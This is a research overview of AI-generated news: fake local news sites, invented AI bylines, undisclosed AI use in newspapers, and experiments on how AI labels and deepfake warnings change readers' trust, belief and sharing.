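This study did measure persuasion, but its comparison was narrow. Every participant saw the same template, so the experiment can't show how much the design or the invented journalists contributed. The AI text was compared only with the older articles, which were copied propaganda and partisan commentary, and not with good newspaper reporting. The most important finding is that the operators more than doubled their output without a detectable loss of credibility.

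The survey also couldn't measure how many people DCWeekly convinced outside the survey. One of the site's fabricated stories, that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, spread through tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. People who saw the story on social media may never have seen DCWeekly's masthead.

### Imitation local papers

Some sites imitate local newspapers while serving a political or commercial agenda. Researchers call them "pink slime", after a cheap filler in processed meat. According to WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026), NewsGuard counted 1,265 of them in the United States in June 2024, more than the 1,213 daily newspapers still operating.

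Much of what pink slime sites, which pose as local news outlets, publish is not false. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025) ran their articles through three fake-news detectors. No detector flagged any of 60% of the articles, and all three flagged only 7%. But the detectors were only 51% to 56% accurate at telling pink slime from local news, little better than chance, so these results are better evidence that the texts look alike than that they are true. Many of the articles are press releases, agency copy or automated reports of genuine data. The sites mislead readers by appearing to be independent local newsrooms.

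Readers do seem to accept that impression, at least for some formats. In *How Sticky Is Pink Slime?*, Darr (2023) showed people the same headline from a fake local newspaper, a fake local website or a real television station. Participants found the fake website as credible as the real station, but the fake newspaper less credible than either. This goes against the old-media heuristic and seems to conflict with the Mannheim result for invented outlets, although Darr compared fake outlets with a real station and the Mannheim study compared them with no source at all.

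Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, tested whether people prefer real local news sites or automated ones with names like *Detroit City Wire*. Harvey reports in *Pink slime alert* that 46% of participants who received no guidance favoured the automated site. Others first received a tip sheet that told them to check bylines and look for information about the site. They used the tips, but 41% still favoured the automated site.

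If each person chose between two sites, 46% is close to the 50% expected by chance. Readers may also prefer a site without trusting it more. Harvey notes that pink slime sites generally lack the intrusive advertisements found on real newspapers' sites, so a reader might like the cleaner page but believe the cluttered one. The small effect of the tip sheet suggests that knowing how to check a site does not determine which one people prefer.

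Few people visit these sites. Local News Initiative's *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023) describes a Stanford study of Americans' web browsing around the 2020 election. Only 3.7% of people visited a pink slime site, compared with 36.4% who visited a local news site, and the heaviest reader in the data opened ten articles. Nobody in the study opened the routine pieces on subjects like gas prices, which made up well over half of what the sites published. Like DCWeekly's rewritten articles, those pieces mainly made the site look like a newspaper.

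The data predate generative AI and cover only visits to the sites, so they miss stories that spread elsewhere. In 2022 one such site, *West Cook News*, falsely reported that a high school near Chicago was introducing race-based grading. The story went viral, and national conservative outlets picked it up.

AI has since made the imitation more detailed. The *South Florida Standard* invented a bilingual editor-in-chief, born in Hialeah and a mother of two, and a staff with headshots and biographies, according to an investigation by *The Florida Trib* that WLRN republished. AI rewrote the site's articles from other outlets' work, producing about three a day, including weekends. The founder of an online reputation company admitted responsibility and showed a reporter that an AI assistant could produce a comparable site in 15 minutes. He or she ran 17 such sites, which had more than 3,500 pages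 and about 44,000 visitors in total.

The founder said the sites were an experiment in influencing search results, so the invented staff served more to make the sites look established to search engines than to persuade readers. The founder said the experiment hadn't worked well because search engines could tell the sites from real newspapers. *Surrey Speak*, a similar site in British Columbia, did harm without needing a large audience. *Inside a Surrey ‘local news’ site run by AI* (Vescera, 2026) found that it had published a false story about a Vancouver politician and an AI-generated picture of a real murder victim.

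Chatbots can give such sites readers they would not otherwise have. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, October 2026) describes a group of sites of unknown origin that ChatGPT cited in its answers but Google's products avoided promoting. Ten of them each promoted one Democrat in a competitive U.S. House race, according to *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The *Kalamazoo Beacon* had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate, and labelled them as "news articles" in its source code, which visitors don't normally see.

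When NPR asked ChatGPT about the races, 19 of its answers, about half, cited at least one article from the network. When asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the *Beacon*'s candidate first and linked to the *Beacon*. A voter reading that answer would have seen a local paper's name attached to a chatbot's recommendation without visiting the paper's page, which had covered no other candidate. NPR asked about competitive races, so the figure doesn't apply to political questions in general, and it is unknown how many real voters saw such answers.

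### Invented authors and undisclosed AI at real outlets

Established publications have used some of the same devices. In 2023 the website Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names and portraits of writers who did not exist. The publisher blamed an outside contractor. Techdirt's *Yet Another Company Caught Using ‘AI’ To Quietly Create Fake Journalists* names the technology site CNET and the newspaper chain Gannett among the companies caught using AI to produce journalism, usually without telling their readers or staff.

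The same article criticises Hoodline, a local news company, for inventing AI "journalists". Miami New Times' *Robo-Reporting* found bylines such as Carlos Mendez and Ethan Anderson on Hoodline's AI-written stories about Miami. A story under the Ethan Anderson byline recycled the newspaper's own scoop about an investigation into a deadly police raid, crediting an invented person with the newspaper's reporting.

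The University of Kansas byline research suggests a motive for inventing a reporter, since a name and biography might prevent the suspicion of AI that a plain "staff writer" credit aroused. An invented reporter also exposes the publisher, because anyone who searches for the reporter's earlier work will find none, which is how *The Florida Trib* could tell that something was wrong with the *Standard*'s staff.

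Most AI text in real newspapers appears without any such device. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, an audit of 186,000 articles, flagged about 9% of them. It classified 5.2% of all the articles as wholly AI-generated and the other flagged articles as a mix of human and AI writing, though the software could not tell what AI had done in the mixed ones. Even at the highest error rate in independent tests, false alarms would account for only about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles.

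AI use was concentrated in newsrooms with few staff. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It reached 31% for articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish. Weather stories, where AI use is fairly harmless, had the highest rate of any subject, but 11.7% of health stories also showed signs of AI. Of the articles classed as wholly AI-generated, 41% contained made-up claims.

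Readers of these articles see a genuine masthead, often one that has served their town for decades. The articles rarely disclose AI use, and 186 of the 200 newspapers the researchers checked had no public policy on it. The audit examined only articles, so it can't show whether readers noticed or believed them. But readers can't easily judge the accuracy of fluent prose about a local health clinic, so they may well rely on the masthead.

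A real person's byline can also appear on AI-written text. At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, the software flagged 4.5% of recent opinion articles, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged pieces carried the names of prominent guests, including senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates. These guests presumably agree with the arguments they signed, but readers may also take the byline to mean that they wrote the text.

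## What does an AI label change in readers' judgement?

An AI label is a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered the content. Such notices were rare in the 2025 audit of American newspapers. A label could make readers think less of the outlet, doubt the claim, find the argument less persuasive, or become less willing to share the story. Researchers measure these outcomes with separate questions because one can change without the others. If the story about lead in Eastmere's school taps carried the line "Generated by AI", a parent could lose respect for the *Courier* and still keep their children away from the taps. Another parent could doubt the story and forward it anyway, just in case.

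### Perceived accuracy

In most experiments, an AI label makes news seem slightly less accurate. In *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) showed 4,034 Americans real headlines with photographs, half of them true, each tagged as written by a human reporter or an "AI reporter". In the larger of their two experiments, 3,029 people each saw only one kind of tag. The AI tag lowered accuracy ratings by 0.076 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and ratings fell for 41 of the 42 headlines. The paper reports the drop as 7.6 percentage points, but it is about 2.5% of the scale's three-point range. In the other experiment, 1,005 people saw a mixture of both tags, and the drop nearly doubled to 0.145, probably because the contrast drew attention to the author.

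The same people trusted AI reporters in general less than human reporters, rating them 2.57 out of 5 against 3.30. Most of that distrust did not carry over to individual headlines, which they seem to have judged mainly by their content.

The penalty was about the same for true headlines (0.068) as for false ones (0.085), so the label made people slightly more sceptical of both without helping them tell which were true.

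In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) investigated what readers think the label means, in two experiments with 4,976 people. In the 2023 experiment, Americans saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts, without a source. Each headline had a version by a journalist and one by ChatGPT. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Without labels, participants had rated those headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the journalists' versions, so the label roughly cancelled the advantage of their wording. Journalists' headlines lost a similar amount when the researchers wrongly labeled them as AI-generated, as an automatic detector might.

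In March 2024, Altay and Gilardi repeated the test in Britain and the United States and told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. One group learned that AI had only polished a journalist's text, another that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points in a group that got no explanation and by 0.08 in the third group. It had no detectable effect in the first two.

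This pattern suggests that readers take a bare "AI-generated" label to mean that AI worked without human supervision. When Altay and Gilardi asked directly, people agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article (5.11 out of 7) and least that it had picked the topic (3.29). The same assumption could explain why people in the Florida State University research found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than "AI-assisted" ones. But the differences between the groups were small, at most 0.14 points on the six-point scale, and among the Americans only the mildest explanation made a significant difference.

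Most of these participants had signed up with survey companies, and such volunteers may not react as the wider public does. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 adults from a panel recruited from random British addresses. All of them read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whatever they earn, on a page that looked like the BBC News site. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report. This label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale.

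Before the article, half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in newsrooms. The explanation reduced the label's penalty by 0.160 points, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to increase the penalty. A rough calculation puts the penalty at about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Part of the penalty may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. In mid-2024, 53% of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about it. The penalty could be smaller now that more people use generative AI, but the experiment would have to be repeated to find out.

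### Trust in the outlet

A label can lower trust in the publisher even when readers find the article just as accurate. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon gave each of 1,483 Americans one of three news articles, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries, or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. A start-up's AI system had written all three, which were attributed to an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in the outlet averaged 5.9 without a label and 5.5 with one, a small effect (*d* ≈ 0.17).

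In Toff and Simon's experiment, ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness hardly changed, with accuracy going from 2.06 to 2.03 on a four-point scale. This result conflicts less than it appears to with the findings of Longoni and colleagues. The spread of the ratings implies a margin of error of about 0.07 points either way, so the experiment could not have ruled out a drop of 0.076 points.

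Trust fell most among people who already trusted the news and those who knew most about how journalists work. People who didn't trust the news at all gave the outlet about the same score with or without the label. Readers who value reporting may have more trust to lose when they learn that a machine wrote the story. These are probably a newspaper's most loyal readers.

Listing the news reports the AI had drawn on largely cancelled the penalty. The list, like the box explaining the reporting in the Missouri thesis, gave readers a reason to think somebody had gathered the facts. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone opened the links, and an unreliable site could print a list just as easily.

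Readers had no earlier opinion of "Intelligent Press", so the label may have affected them more than it would have at a newspaper they knew. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) used a real outlet, *The Conversation*. They gave 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California, with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image. Half of each group also saw a caption crediting the photograph or labelling the image as AI. Ratings of the outlet's quality were nearly the same across the four versions. The only significant difference was that readers rated the outlet lower with the labelled AI image than with the credited photograph.

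The damage also seems to be limited to the outlet or article that carries the label. In both of Altay and Gilardi's experiments, people who had seen labelled headlines trusted the news in general as much as people who had not. Wang and colleagues found no increase in concern about online misinformation.

### Persuasion

People may rate a text as less accurate and still be persuaded by it. In July 2024, for *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after they read an argument by GPT-4o on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no author.

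The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label and 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, but neither difference was significant. Judging by the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the messages' effect by at most about 1.7 points compared with no label, less than a fifth of the average. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people found the messages or how willing they were to share them.

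The participants had understood the label, since 94.6% of those told that AI wrote the message believed it had. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), a news report on the study, gives 92% for the AI and human labels combined. Without a label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

Some features of the experiment probably helped the AI-labelled message. The label flatteringly described the AI as an "expert AI model". The researchers chose subjects on which few people had firm views, and the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsements, which readers can weigh whoever wrote them. The label might weaken an emotional appeal or a personal story more. Even in this experiment, older people's views moved about three points less when the label named AI than when it named a human expert.

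Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which identical arguments persuaded people less under an AI label than under a human one, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another study, disclosing AI use had minimal effect, if any, when the message suited the reader's personality. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing AI with a named expert. Gallegos and colleagues argue that an unlabelled group is the better comparison, because most proposed rules would leave human writing unlabelled. In their experiment, the AI-labelled group also differed least from the unlabelled group.

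In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the label did not change support for universal basic income, but it slightly lowered interest in learning more about it, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. The result on support is limited evidence about persuasion because everyone read an article and gave their opinion only afterwards, so the article may not have persuaded anyone.

### Videos that viewers know are fake

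A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video that appears to show people saying or doing things they never did. A warning on a deepfake goes further than an ordinary AI label, because it implies that the event on screen did not happen. Many viewers still don't disregard the video completely.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In two, participants watched a video of a fictional council official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitting to taking a bribe. In the other, they watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video they were about to watch was a deepfake. Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with "impossible to say" in the middle.

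In the 275-person experiment, viewers of the fake bribery video gave an average guilt rating of 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with one. A control group, which could not hear the incriminating words over background noise, gave −0.29. The warning therefore removed about 60% of the video's influence. Similarly, 87.5% of unwarned viewers and 56% of warned viewers judged the influencer guilty because of the video.

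Some viewers who believe a warning that a video is fake are still influenced by it. Across Clark and Lewandowsky's three experiments, between 45% and 54% of the warned viewers who agreed that the video was fake still relied on its content to reach a guilty verdict. Some may have treated the video as part of a story, as people do when they judge a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out that the way they framed the task affected the results. Participants also had almost no other information about the official or the influencer, whereas in a real scandal people would have other reports.

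A general reminder that deepfakes exist reduced guilt ratings almost as much as the specific warning did, to 0.73, although it made people no more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered guilt ratings among viewers of a genuine recording, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such general warnings because they weaken real evidence too.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main result in two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. An AI-generated witness in a podcast clip accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Viewers who had read a warning thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but still guiltier than people who had only read about the crash. In one experiment, a voiceover told some participants that the witness had fraud convictions. The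 warning and the voiceover together only about halved the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation gives people an answer to the question of who was driving. Rejecting it leaves them without one, since the experiment offered no other suspect. The warning in their experiment appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, so a small label on a busy feed would probably have less effect.

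### Sharing, process labels and harm labels

AI labels have even less effect on whether people say they would share something. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) distinguish process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. In late 2023 they tested both on 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI images that had circulated online. Each person saw one post and said how likely they were to share, like or comment on it. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its claim.

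In the October experiment, with 3,223 people, the process label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and barely changed sharing, liking and commenting. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and a "False" label by 0.23, and both also made people less willing to share the post.

The December experiment, with 4,356 people, combined the two kinds of label. A label that both named AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. On average, naming AI lowered belief by 0.18 and the warning lowered it by 0.14, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. The effects on sharing were small, and many were not significant. The label that only named AI again made no significant difference to any form of engagement.

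Forgetting can't explain the label's weak effect on sharing, because people answered the sharing question right after seeing the post. They may share an image because it is funny or striking, whether or not they think it shows a real event. But the experiment measured stated intentions, and participants didn't risk being mocked by friends for posting a fake.

Altay and Gilardi found that labelling false headlines "False" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 0.56 points, about three times the 0.17-point drop from the AI label. They conclude that false AI-generated content should be labelled as false. This takes more work than adding an AI label, because somebody has to check the claim, whereas an AI label requires only knowing how the content was made.

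### One line or a paragraph

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), a small laboratory study, found that explaining AI use in detail lowered readers' trust, though it might be expected to reassure readers who assume the worst about a bare AI label. The 34 participants read short news articles in three sessions, the first without disclosures. In the other two, one group saw a single line at the top of each article, for example that an AI tool had largely generated it. The other group saw a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the result, and gave an address for reporting errors.

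Readers' trust in the articles averaged 10.4 out of 15 with a one-line AI disclosure, 10.3 with no disclosure and 9.9 with a paragraph-long one. The drop came from lifestyle articles, while trust in political ones stayed level. Without a disclosure, 50% of readers were willing to subscribe to the outlet, compared with 44% with the one-line disclosure and 28% with the paragraph. Readers also used tokens they believed were limited to see an article's source more often when there was a disclosure. But in interviews, more of them said they did this out of interest in the subject than out of a lack of trust.

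About two-thirds of participants still preferred the paragraph because it told them more. Most who preferred the single line wanted to be able to click it for details.

The paragraph-long disclosure mentioned a human editor, which should have reassured readers if Altay and Gilardi are right about what worries them. It may have failed to do so because it sat above every article and kept reminding people about AI, whereas Altay and Gilardi explained their label in the instructions, before people saw any headlines. The result could also be due to chance or the study's design. Each group had only about 17 people, the overall gap in subscriptions was not quite significant, and the session without disclosures always came first, so boredom could have lowered the later scores. The study gives newsrooms little reason to cut their notices to one line, but it casts doubt on the idea that more detail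 always reassures readers.

### Noticing and remembering the label

A label can't affect people who don't see it, and many don't, even in experiments. After participants in the study by Adena and colleagues had read the article, the researchers asked them whether its picture was AI-generated:

| Picture | Share who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph with agency credit | 42.9% |
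| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image with AI label | 51.6% |

Nearly half of the people who saw the labelled image said it wasn't AI-generated, even though the caption named DALL·E, the OpenAI tool that made it. Participants had to answer yes or no, so guessing alone would produce figures near 50%. They spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they had not skipped it.

The pictures and labels had little effect on whether people asked for the outlet's newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group did, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about eight percentage points. Gilardi and colleagues also found no lasting negative effect in Switzerland, where readers who learned about the AI afterwards were more willing to continue reading.

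Readers' beliefs about the picture were linked to larger differences. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter and thought less of the outlet, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that the belief causes the behaviour, but the experiment did not assign beliefs at random, and it asked about the picture after offering the newsletter. Someone who disliked the article could have decided that its picture was probably fake. When the researchers used only the part of the belief that the label had changed, the effect on newsletter demand was too uncertain to count as evidence, though ratings of the outlet did fall.

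In the main experiment by Longoni and colleagues, 18% of participants could not correctly say afterwards whether their headlines came from a human or an AI reporter, although they had seen at least 30 headlines with the same tag. Prajod and colleagues told their 40 participants to read the disclosure before each article, but six later said they had missed or skipped it in at least one session, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The share of readers who miss a label is presumably much higher on an ordinary news site, where nobody tells them to look for it.

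### When a label helps false claims

One experiment found that AI labels make false information more believable. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight posts in the style of Weibo, a social network similar to X. GPT-4 wrote the posts, which covered food safety and disease prevention. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Posts appeared at random with or without a red notice at the top, with the text that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

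The AI label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. It raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71 points, according to the coefficients of Lin and Zhang's statistical model. Participants rated accurate posts about 0.84 points more credible than false ones when neither had a label, but this gap disappeared when both had one.

Lin and Zhang explain this partly by the machine heuristic, the idea that computers are objective. This idea may make a false post full of apparent facts more credible, while an accurate explanation loses the authority of a human expert. They add that Chinese public opinion is relatively favourable to AI. People with more negative attitudes to AI showed a smaller boost for the false food posts, which fits the explanation, but the experiment had no participants from other countries for comparison.

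The boost in credibility for false posts needs confirmation. It is several times larger than the other effects of AI labels on perceived accuracy, and it goes in the opposite direction to the results for false headlines (Longoni and colleagues; Altay and Gilardi) and misleading images (Wittenberg and colleagues). It is based on only four false posts, which the researchers chose because a pre-test group scored them low, between 1.5 and 2.5, so their scores had more room to rise than to fall. The boost was about one point for the food posts, so it must have been much smaller for the disease posts. The loss of credibility for accurate posts, by contrast, agrees with most of the other research.

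### Why the results differ

Expressing each change as a share of the length of its rating scale makes the experiments easier to compare:

| Experiment | Content | Compared with | Change in perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues, one tag per person | Real headlines | "Human reporter" | −2.5% |
| Longoni and colleagues, both tags | Real headlines | "Human reporter" | −4.8% |
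| Altay and Gilardi, 2023 | ChatGPT headlines | No label | −4.2% |
| Altay and Gilardi, 2024 | ChatGPT headlines | No label | −2.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Policy article | No label | −4.1% |
| Toff and Simon | AI-written articles | No label | −1.0%, not significant |
| Lin and Zhang, accurate posts | AI-written science posts | No label | −5.2% |
| Lin and Zhang, false posts | AI-written science posts | No label | About +18% |

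*Lin and Zhang asked about credibility; the others asked about accuracy.*

Apart from Lin and Zhang's false posts, the changes all lie between −1% and about −5%. The type of sample probably explains little of the disagreement about accuracy. Wang and colleagues suspected that earlier findings were mixed because researchers had relied on volunteers, but their own result, from a random sample, falls within the range found with volunteers. Differences in wording and chance variation, which is expected when effects are small, seem more likely causes.

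The findings differ more between outcomes. The label's effect on persuasion was close to zero in the best test, but its effect on belief in images was clear. One possible reason is that pictures and arguments support claims in different ways. A photograph of a flood is evidence only if a camera was there, so learning that AI made it removes most of its value as evidence. An argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. A news report falls in between, because readers can't check most of its facts and have to assume that a reporter did. This explanation fits the results, but none of the experiments tested it by putting the same label on one claim in several formats.

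Most of these experiments took place between 2022 and 2024, when AI labels were still new. Wang and colleagues found that a short explanation reduced the penalty, which suggests that the penalty may shrink as people get used to AI. It could also grow if people see more bad AI content and start to treat the label as a warning.

### The case for labels and the case against

One argument for labels is that readers want them. More than 80% of Toff and Simon's participants thought that news organisations should tell people when they use AI, whether or not they had just seen a label. Most of Altay and Gilardi's participants also supported labelling. People may be entitled to know how a story was made even if knowing doesn't change their minds, and Gallegos and colleagues accept that labels are useful for transparency although they don't reduce persuasion. The side effects are modest, since labels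 did not reduce general trust in news or support for a policy. For deepfakes, a specific warning removed a substantial part, though not all, of the video's influence.

The case against AI labels rests on fairness and incentives. A label reduces the credibility of true and false stories by about the same amount. It also reduces the credibility of a journalist's own work if a detector labels it by mistake. An outlet that discloses its use of AI loses some trust, while a competitor that keeps quiet loses none unless someone finds out. Toff and Simon call this the "dilemma of AI disclosure". The dilemma gives an advantage to the least scrupulous publishers, because they are the least likely to label their content.

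Readers would often be right to trust an AI-labelled article slightly less than an unlabelled one, since the newspaper audit found made-up claims far more often in articles flagged as AI-generated. But this would be unfair to an accurate article that an editor had checked. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that labels could partly fix this by stating what the AI did. A careful newsroom would lose less trust with the label "AI helped edit this article", if that was true, than with "AI-generated".

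How much the drawbacks matter depends on what the label is for. If it is meant to tell people how something was made, a small drop in trust is acceptable. A process label does little to protect against false claims, because it doesn't help readers tell true from false and hardly affects what they say they would share. Harm labels have a larger effect on both belief and sharing, but they depend on fact-checkers reaching the content before its audience does.

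## What do readers infer when there is no label?

Platforms and publishers label only some AI-made content. Suppose a parent in Eastmere scrolls past several pictures marked "AI-generated" and then reaches an unmarked photo of an inspector filling a bottle at a school tap. The parent may take the missing label as a sign that the photo is real. People trust unlabelled content more because other content carries labels, which is known as the implied authenticity effect. An AI-made picture that was labelled when it first appeared can gain the same trust once somebody reposts it without the label.

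When an image has no AI label, readers may infer that a camera took it, that the claim beside it is true, or both. AI labels address only the first inference. Even a perfect labeling system would not mark a genuine photograph of a school tap posted with a false caption.

### Fact-check warnings and the implied truth effect

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Implied Truth Effect* that fact-checking warnings on some false headlines make the remaining headlines look as if they had passed a check. A reader who sees no warning can't tell whether fact-checkers approved the headline or never looked at it. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief with new evidence, they showed that even a perfectly rational reader would trust unmarked headlines more.

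Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false, and fact-checkers examine 40 of the 100, correctly identifying 20 as true and 20 as false. If they put warnings on the 20 false headlines, 50 of the remaining 80 are true, so an unmarked headline is now 63% likely to be true instead of 50%. If they also marked the 20 true headlines, half of the 60 unmarked ones would be true, and readers could infer nothing from a missing mark.

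In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook used at the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of the tagged headlines by 0.032 and raised that of the untagged ones by 0.011, whether they were true or false. Both effects are small, but the unwanted increase was about a third the size of the intended decrease.

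In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines were stamped, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines had "FALSE" stamped across them in red, the figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped headlines and rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without a stamp.

Warnings can therefore do net harm if they reach too few false headlines. Based on the first experiment, they reduce average belief in false headlines only if they cover more than about a quarter of them. Based on the second, they need to cover about a third to reduce sharing. These thresholds assume that the boost to unmarked headlines stays the same however rare the warnings are, but it probably shrinks when readers know that fact-checkers examine very little.

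### Whether AI labels have the same effect

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) ran the best-documented test with AI labels, reported in *Implied Authenticity Effect*. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly political. Six contained real news photographs, and six contained images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a notice headed either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each picture had happened.

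Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. The margin of error runs from 0.014 to 0.100, so the increase is probably real but could be very small.

When Pawelczyk and colleagues separated the unlabelled images into real photographs and AI-generated images, only the photographs showed a statistically significant increase. The increase for the AI images was about half as large and could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to establish whether the two kinds differed. If real photographs account for most of the effect, much of it is beneficial, because people tend to be too suspicious of true news.

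Even if unlabelled AI images gained as much belief as the average unlabelled image, labelling more than about a sixth of AI images would still reduce overall belief in them. This threshold is lower than the one for fact-check warnings, but it comes from a young, well-educated sample with strong internet skills.

Two larger pieces of research reached different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling only some AI images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also lowered belief in true claims and willingness to share them. In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found that earlier labels had almost no overall effect on how people judged later unlabelled AI images. They attribute this to two opposing reactions, in which the labels made unlabelled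 images seem more authentic but also made people warier in general by reminding them that AI images were around. The overall effect is probably a safer finding than the two reactions, since separating them within one person's judgement takes more assumptions.

An older experiment fits the idea that labels can spread suspicion. Participants saw identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, which were described as the work of either AI or a person. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the AI description lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of the two. People who see labels on some items in a feed learn that they are looking at such a mixture.

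Altay and Gilardi found no boost for unlabelled headlines, perhaps because readers care less about whether a person wrote a headline than about whether a camera took a photograph.

### When readers treat the label as a verdict

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) found in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that labels distorted people's judgements of the claims themselves. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a caption. The posts paired AI or human-made images with true or false claims, with six posts for each combination. One false post used a real photograph to claim that a new species had appeared at Chernobyl.

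A control group saw no labels. A second group saw a label on every AI image. In the last group, one-third of the AI images had no label and one-third of the real photographs were labelled "AI-Generated".

Before the experiment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues set out three ways people might respond to labels. They might think harder about every post, think harder only about the labelled ones, or simply take labelled posts as false and unlabelled posts as true. The results fitted the third. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not, using rough estimates calculated from the study's statistical model.

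| Image | Claim | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | About 3 points more |
| AI-generated | True | About 5 points fewer |
| Human-made | False | About 3 points fewer |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

*Changes are in percentage points.*

Labels made people more accurate on false claims with AI images, which is the benefit lawmakers and platforms hope for. But accuracy fell by as much on false claims with real photographs, which people believed more often when labels were in use, and by more on true claims with AI images. People's overall ability to tell true from false fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a measure where 0 means guessing, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Labels did not change people's confidence in their answers.

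Readers may have believed captioned photographs more because they took the missing label as an assurance. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest another explanation, that labels draw people's attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as putting a false caption on a genuine photograph. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. Half of its images were AI-generated, an unusually high share, and the researchers found so few real examples of true posts with AI pictures that they had to create some by rewriting false captions.

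Even so, 75.7% of participants who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms, and 58% thought the labels had influenced their answers at least a little.

### What a missing label is worth

How much trust a missing label deserves depends on how many AI-made posts have one. Imagine 1,000 posts, of which 300 are AI-made. Platforms label 33% of the AI-made posts and none of the human-made ones, so 99 posts carry a label and 901 do not. Of those 901, 201 are AI-made. The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is therefore

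0.30 × 0.67 / (1 − 0.30 × 0.33) ≈ 22%.

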